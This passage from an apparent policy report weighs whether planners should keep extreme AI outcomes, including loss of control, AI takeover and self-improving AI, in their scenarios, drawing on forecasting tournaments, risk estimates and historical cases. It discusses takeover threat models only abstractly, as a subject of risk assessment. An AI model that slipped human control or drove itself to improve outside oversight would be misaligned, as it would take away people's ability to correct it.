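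Philosophers have not abandoned fanaticism altogether, because avoiding it creates problems of its own. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone has one year to live, and the devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten happy years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. He then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, but after about 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹. To avoid this result, a person must refuse a trade that offers a much larger reward at a slightly lower probability, or accept that a series of improvements can leave them worse off. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every approach to such cases has serious problems.

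In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) offer a solution that doesn't need a threshold. Anyone who takes a very unlikely reward seriously should also consider other unlikely possibilities, some of which favour the opposite choice. For example, a government might pause AI research for a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, but the pause might also have a one in a trillion chance of causing it. Without evidence that either is more likely, neither is a reason to act.

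### Are AI risk estimates small enough to ignore?

Arguments about outcomes with a one-in-a-trillion chance matter little if the probability of an AI catastrophe is nearer one in a hundred. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century was 5%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates aimed to show that such figures were misleading, and calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that building AI from language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%.

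| Estimate or threshold | Probability |
|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | 1 in 20 |
| Bates | About 1 in 60 |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | 1 in 2,000 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 144,768 |
| Monton's threshold | About 1 in 2 quadrillion |

The estimates cover different events and periods, but even the lowest is five times Buffon's threshold and about a trillion times Monton's. Anyone who wants to ignore AI catastrophe as too improbable would therefore have to defend a much lower probability. Newport might, since he thinks superintelligence may be impossible. But one can't consistently argue both that the probability is too small to matter and that nobody can estimate it.

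It is sensible to compare the threshold with the combined effect of all AI safety measures. A more careful sceptic could instead compare it with the chance that a particular decision prevents the catastrophe. If a new reporting rule for AI companies reduced the risk by one in ten million, that reduction would be below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, although the probability of the catastrophe itself is not. But most public safety measures have small effects individually. A single road sign or vaccination rarely saves a life, and governments still pay for them because the whole programme saves many.

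### Estimates too weak to guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a stronger argument for setting the probabilities aside. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

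Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from similar drivers' records, but there is no set of similar events for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory predicts technological progress or how people will govern it. Estimates of extinction from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

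Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't make the estimate credible, because it can't reveal a habit of overestimating very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of questions. Confidence that the first is better would require on the order of 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

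A long enough list of unlikely events can reveal this kind of overestimation, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that it is undetectable in practice. Their calculation mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. Suppose instead that the list contains only rare events, and a forecaster has given a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If the 1% figures were correct, about ten should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 23,000. The harder problem is that such a list cannot show whether someone who is good at estimating the chance of a coup is also good at estimating the chance of an AI takeover.

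Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they examine only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because in their view the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and should have to justify them. That is a fair rule for deciding whether to ban something, but it is less suitable for deciding what to study, because writing a scenario restricts nobody and doesn't require a probability.

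Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is also a confident claim about something nobody can measure. One reader asked in the comments whether uncertainty weakens both sides of the argument. The reader also pointed to a gap in their recommendations, which favored policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and suggested that policies should also help if it is high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology and not the systems people fear.

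Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, is by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus. It defends probabilities, arguing that they make people accountable for their predictions about AI and can complement scenarios. Accountability is a good reason to record forecasts of events whose outcomes will soon be known, but a much weaker reason to record forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened.

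### Resilience in place of forecasts

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to cope with harm, over policies designed around superintelligence. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against cyberattacks.

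Another group of proposals, such as releasing AI models openly and promoting competition between companies, is harder to assess. The essay accepts that these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends pursuing them cautiously while becoming readier to change course. Putting a policy in this group requires considering what it would do in a world with superintelligence, so a team that had excluded that outcome could not tell which of its policies were "no regret" and which might do harm if superintelligence arrived. To be ready to change course, the team would also need some idea of what would justify the change, and enough time to act on it.

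The essay predicts major change. It compares AI to the industrial revolution, and Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe transformative effects that unfold over decades. They also address how prepared people are for catastrophic risks, with the answer "We have work to do but we're on track". That answer is a judgement about risk even though it gives no number, and readers need the reasons for it as much as they would for an estimate of 5%.

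The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a middle ground between their view and the rapid takeover in the scenario *AI 2027* is hard to find. If so, averaging the two into one moderate scenario would represent neither. A foresight team would do better to keep both and see which policies work in each.

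In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

In September 2026, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's data about how much of its research AI was doing. He did not think the data showed that superintelligence was close. AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies but had not made software engineers obsolete, and he expected research to go the same way, with people still doing the work that is hard to define as a task. But he warned that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, could upset the balance that keeps humans in control. He thought such a loop was arguably a better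 target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. He reached this practical proposal by thinking through an extreme outcome, without estimating its probability.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shares many of Narayanan's doubts about imminent superintelligence but admits that he knows of no knockdown argument against it. He concludes that sceptics must allow for being wrong in society's collective decisions. He also thinks their best arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. A planner who accepts those arguments has a reason to move superintelligence to a later date rather than leave it out.

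### Unstated assumptions in 81 papers

Some sceptics argue that the literature on AI catastrophe is too poor to deserve much weight. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and anything that didn't fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

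Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Almost none discussed what that growth would need, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. Many papers calculated probabilities or dates, which the researchers think makes speculation look precise. Some assumed that AI would become conscious, without explaining how. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote one of the exceptions, arguing that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway improvement.

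These criticisms are useful, since a scenario in which AI takes over the world by 2035 should explain where the AI gets its electricity. But a missing premise doesn't make the conclusion false, and writers can add the premise. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, for example, includes an arms race, government partnerships and control of access to the best systems. Most accounts of catastrophe also don't require the AI to be conscious, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything.

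The review mostly uses words such as "many" and "almost no" to describe how common an assumption is, so readers can't tell whether a weakness affects 30 papers or 60. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover all publications, and that critics of existential-risk research seem to publish elsewhere. Much of the influential writing on the other side is also in books, reports and blogs. The researchers did not examine an equivalent set of papers predicting that AI would stay under control, and those papers might leave just as much unsaid.

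Their conclusion that AI catastrophe is more of a "wishful worry" than a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise therefore goes beyond their evidence. Their findings are a good reason to demand better scenarios. Excluding the subject because the existing work is weak would make that work less likely to improve.

### Predictions of extremes that failed

Planners have often been right to ignore people who predicted extreme outcomes. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and other countries killed millions of people that decade, far fewer than he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice were already spreading through Asia when he wrote. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes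 in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

Some people drew dangerous conclusions from the prediction. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock proposed that the United States stop sending food to countries it could not save, including India, and Ehrlich supported the idea. If the American government had followed their advice, it might have caused a famine. They mistakenly treated an extreme outcome as certain. A planner who treated mass famine as one possibility would have had a good reason to invest in better crops, as several governments and foundations did.

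Two founders of AI research made confident predictions too, and both were wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. A government planning for 1985 lost nothing by ignoring these predictions. Disappointment with such promises also contributed to cuts in British funding for AI research in the 1970s.

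These failures are evidence that experts can be far too optimistic about dates, but weaker evidence that the predicted event will never happen. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Williams recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Someone who had concluded from the missed 1968 deadline that AI would never contribute to mathematics would have been wrong.

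Newport calls today's hopes for self-improving AI a "warmed-over" version of an idea from the 1960s. A prediction that keeps failing should lose some credibility, but how much depends on whether the reasons for the earlier failures still apply. Simon's computers had a tiny fraction of today's computing power and could not learn from large amounts of text.

Like the disasters that planners excluded, these failures are hand-picked, so they don't show how often it is right to dismiss an extreme prediction. To find out, someone would have to collect such predictions before their outcomes were known and then count how many came true.

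### The year 2000 bug

A predicted disaster is harder to learn from if people tried to prevent it. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, some people feared that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments worldwide spent what is commonly estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

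Sceptics point out that some countries, including Italy and Russia, did much less to prepare and also had few serious problems. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, or that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. But those countries depended less on computers and used some software that companies elsewhere had already corrected, so their experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

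Some of the errors that programmers missed did cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Nobody knows how much damage the bug would have done without the repairs.

Preparing for the Y2K bug was comparatively easy to justify. Engineers knew the date, could find the faulty code and could test a system by setting its clock forward. No one can run an equivalent test for losing control of a superintelligence that does not yet exist. But Y2K shows why the absence of a disaster is poor evidence that planners should have left it out, at least when people acted on the warning. If AI companies adopt strict controls and nothing terrible happens, people will also argue about whether those controls were needed.

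### When an extreme becomes business as usual

Including an extreme outcome carelessly can also mislead people. For example, climate researchers designed RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions, around 2010 to represent the high end of what might happen without climate policy. Many later studies called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the expected future.

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) criticised presenting a worst-case emissions pathway as the most likely outcome. The pathway leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100 and would need coal use to increase about fivefold by then. They thought policies at the time pointed to roughly 3°C. They argued that treating the worst case as the most likely one could make cutting emissions look harder than it is and lead to poor planning. They still thought researchers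 should use the pathway to explore extreme risks, provided that they labelled it properly.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 because total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it, and because they thought it remained useful for planning up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on including emissions from land use, which are uncertain. The disagreement was partly about the period being considered, since a pathway can be reasonably close to actual emissions for 20 years and still become very unlikely by 2100.

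The newest scenarios for comparing climate models, CMIP7, have a lower upper limit on emissions than the previous set. Their designers judged the old high emissions implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, countries had adopted climate policies and recent emissions had grown more slowly. They kept a high scenario, with emissions as high as they still considered plausible. They handled the exclusion better than planners did in most of the cases from other disasters, because they had years of evidence, explained what had changed and replaced the old extreme with a new one.

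Other researchers think climate science pays too little attention to extreme warming. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mentioned different temperature increases and found that warming of 3°C or more appeared less often than its probability would justify. A second study, in 2022, found that the reports' focus had moved further towards lower temperatures. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers knew too little about how warming might lead to mass deaths or the collapse of societies, and called for a special IPCC report on catastrophe. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate such risks, and pointed to the heavy use of extreme emissions scenarios.

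Both complaints can be right, because they are about different parts of the research. Researchers might assume the emissions in RCP8.5 and calculate how much less wheat farmers would grow, without asking what governments would do if harvests failed in several countries at once. Their study would exaggerate the likely emissions and still leave out the catastrophe. The OECD's description of superintelligence similarly covers what such systems could do but not what would happen to people.

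Lower emissions do not rule out extreme warming. The climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expect, or warming may release more carbon from soils and permafrost. So a researcher who drops RCP8.5 because the world won't burn that much coal still has a reason to study 4°C of warming.

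## Have forecasters given extreme AI outcomes too little probability?

Since 2022, most forecasters have given fast AI progress too little probability, especially in mathematics and coding. Forecasts about driverless cars and jobs have more often overestimated change. In most cases, people had considered the outcome that later happened but thought it unlikely, so they misjudged it rather than left it out. Nobody can yet tell from this record whether forecasters also underestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

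### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in earlier competitions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar risks. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the period to 2100. Over four stages, participants explained their forecasts, read each other's reasons and could revise their forecasts.

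The institute could not wait until 2100 to see whose forecasts were most accurate, so it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what the other participants would forecast.

The table gives each group's median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The totals for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the experts' figure for AI catastrophe comes from the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

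| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Some participants later blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting their own reasoning by the time it came. The lasting disagreement is therefore weak evidence that each side heard and rejected the other's best arguments.

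Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Someone whose views are close to the middle of the group will find it easier to guess where the middle is, whether or not the group is right, so this result may not mean that careful forecasters worry less.

The experts may also have been unusually worried. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have had stronger views. However, the median in the larger 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so the tournament's 3% does not look too high by comparison.

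The wording of such questions can matter more than who answers them. In a separate survey of the public, people asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about these probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between those two groups' estimates.

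### Four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how participants did on the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three used standard benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

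| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong about all four results. The table is therefore better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate ones. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 on the experts', but if they always came together, it could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

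The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

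Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen can score well on such questions and still miss the few events that matter most.

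The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. They may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they were not more accurate than extrapolating past trends.

### Predicting a Millennium Prize solution

In 2025 the institute began a monthly survey to track what experts and the public believe about AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One early question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Only one had been solved, and the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve it.

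According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 gave a median of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. In November, an Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Claude posted a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that also covers a more general version of it, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

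Experts who gave low estimates in 2025 often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also thought that current kinds of AI could apply known techniques but not produce the new concepts these problems needed. Experts who gave high estimates cited AI's rapid progress on mathematical tests and a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The experts who gave low estimates usually ignored that remark or dismissed it as corporate publicity.

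Some of the low estimates may still turn out to be right, because the question depends on the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians before awarding a prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says this delay is why he gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. A proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028, so the panel's 10% for 2027 will count as too high. The process took more than seven years for the one problem solved earlier, and a similar delay would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well, even though OpenAI published its solution in 2026.

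*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind OpenAI solved in 2026 was about 2054, 28 years after OpenAI published its solution. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one of the few predictions of such progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

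### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in coding and how much money AI would earn. Todd, who joined the expert panel in August 2025, expected faster progress than most of its members on the first two measures in the table.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
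| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Panel experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third forecast became outdated especially quickly. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for a new Anthropic model.

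Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he was unsure whether this would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so at the same rate a model at 10% should reach about 20%, not 12%.

The panel has since raised its expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. They still thought a technology on the scale of electricity was the most likely outcome, at 35%. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was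 2050.

The AGI question is easy to misread because panellists are predicting what other panellists will eventually say. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because of confusion over a similarly framed question.

Even people who expected very fast progress have had to move their forecasts to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence in 2027. By January 2026 the group had moved its forecasts later, expecting AI that could code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for fully automated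 coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

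Their main reason was a METR study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined set of tests, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

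That surprise depends on METR's estimate. The overall figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.08, which would have been much less surprising. The public version of METR's report also omits the evidence for its view that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

The new dates are forecasts too, so they are not evidence that people who expect slower progress are wrong. The AI Futures Project has changed its expectations by several years in less than 12 months, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of its dates.

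### Forecasts that expected too much

Many famous predictions about AI were too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 famous predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

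The website collects the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed. Some of the failed predictions were wrong mainly about timing. By September 2026 AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, roughly a year later than predicted. Todd thinks AI company leaders have generally been only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

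Predictions of large effects on jobs have been less accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

Driverless cars have also taken much longer than some people expected. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The expert panel's median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, a 27-fold increase in about three years. Mayland expected the share to double each year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He thought experts were paying too little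 attention to manufacturing and to the need to satisfy regulators city by city. Neither forecast has resolved yet.

The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that actual progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a software test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Revenue was an exception, as the scenario had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

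Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers, and to overestimate how soon it will replace workers or drivers. A planner who raised every AI forecast to correct the underestimates would make the overestimates worse.

### The lowest setting in the British scenarios

GO-Science's British scenarios of June 2026 provide another comparison. At their lowest level of AI capability for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In the two scenarios that use this level, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI still has trouble producing original insights in 2030.

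That description no longer fits mathematics. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and the Anthropic mathematician posted the Riemann proof in November. A person worked with Claude on that proof, so it may not show AI acting autonomously, but AI that solves hundreds of open problems is clearly not struggling to produce original insights. Progress in these scenarios slows only after 2028, so their AI should be more capable in 2030 than real AI was in 2026.

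The rest of the description may still hold. Even in Slow Burn, GO-Science expected AI to outperform experts in fields with checkable answers. Mathematics is such a field, since mathematicians can check a proof, although GO-Science named only software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. AI could still be poor at negotiating, setting goals or remembering what it learns on the job. The public opposition and legal problems in Slow Burn could continue however good AI becomes at mathematics.

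GO-Science included AI that makes breakthroughs at the top of its capability scale, and wrote that neither end of the scale was an absolute limit. But it misjudged the timing. It treated such breakthroughs as uncertain for 2030, and they happened in mathematics within five months. A department that uses Slow Burn as its mild case should therefore update the scenario's account of research before relying on it.

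### Why catastrophe is harder to test

Forecasters' mistakes about AI progress do not show that they have also underestimated the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried also gave surprisingly similar forecasts on short-term questions, so the outcomes could reveal little about which group was right.

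The absence of a catastrophe so far is also very weak evidence about which group is right. If each group's probability of an AI catastrophe is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' 12% implies about a 0.6% chance by late 2026, and the superforecasters' 2.13% implies about 0.1%. Both groups would therefore have expected no catastrophe by now, so a reader who started with equal confidence in them should now favour the superforecasters by only about 50.1% to 49.9%.

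The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The 2030 results will be another good test of forecasts about progress, but not of forecasts about catastrophe. The superforecasters' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and even if the true chance were 100 times higher, there would still be a 99% chance of no catastrophe.

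Faster progress gives some people a reason to raise their estimates. When superforecasters assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to over 1.5%. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. A superforecaster who now considers it almost certain should raise their extinction estimate to at least 1.5%, if the earlier reasoning still seems right to them.

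That is still only half the AI experts' 3%, so disagreement about the speed of progress may explain just part of the gap. The rest would come from disagreement about other questions, such as whether people can control very capable AI and whether governments would act in time. The superforecaster might give a probability above 1.5% if AGI seems likely by 2030, because that would leave much less time to make it safe.

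Forecasts about how governments and societies will respond to AI have a weaker record than forecasts about the technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the future of AI that Kokotajlo wrote before ChatGPT existed. The story's technical predictions mostly came true, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Someone who was right about how capable AI would become could therefore still overestimate or underestimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe.

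### Misjudgement and exclusion

The forecasters in the tournament and the expert panel included the extreme outcomes that later happened. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, which was too low. About nine in ten of the panel's experts gave AI at least a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A longer list of outcomes would not have helped, just as it would not have helped the Lehman Brothers analysts before the housing crash.

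The tournament's organisers cut off some charts slightly above the 95th percentile of answers, which hid some extreme answers. The chart for extinction from AI by 2030 therefore left out one superforecaster's initial answer of 21.9%, when the median was 0.0001%.

A misjudged probability can also lead planners to exclude an outcome later, if they use it to decide what to study. Suppose a government team in 2022 had dropped every outcome with less than a 5% chance. It would have dropped an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 if it had used the superforecasters' figures, but not if it had used the experts' 8.6%.

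## Which methods keep extreme outcomes in view, and do they work?

Several methods make a team work through an extreme outcome before rejecting it. Some evidence suggests that these methods help people think of more causes or predict how rivals will act, but there is very little evidence that they lead to better decisions, and almost none about AI. Working through a detailed story about a disaster also makes it seem more likely than it is. Estimating the probability separately helps with this, but people are bad at estimating very small probabilities.

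### Four futures, one of them a collapse

Jim Dator, a futures researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected images of the future from company plans, laws, opinion polls and science fiction. He decided that nearly all of them belonged to one of four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline (society organises itself around limits or shared values) and transformation (technology changes life, and perhaps humanity itself). Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, tells organisers to use at least one future of each type. A team studying AI and jobs might write these:

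- **Continued growth.** AI raises output, and most people still have jobs.
- **Collapse.** Attacks by AI systems shut down banks and power grids, and the economy shrinks by a third.
- **Discipline.** Governments limit how capable AI can become and reserve some work for people.
- **Transformation.** AI does almost all work, and few people need a job.

Participants split into groups of up to ten. Each group gets one future and doesn't see the others. Its members have to treat that future as the world they were born into, without arguing about whether it would happen. They discuss which of today's problems have gone and which new ones have appeared. They judge how probable and desirable the future is only after this discussion. Finally, they list five things to do now to bring about the good parts and five to prevent the bad ones.

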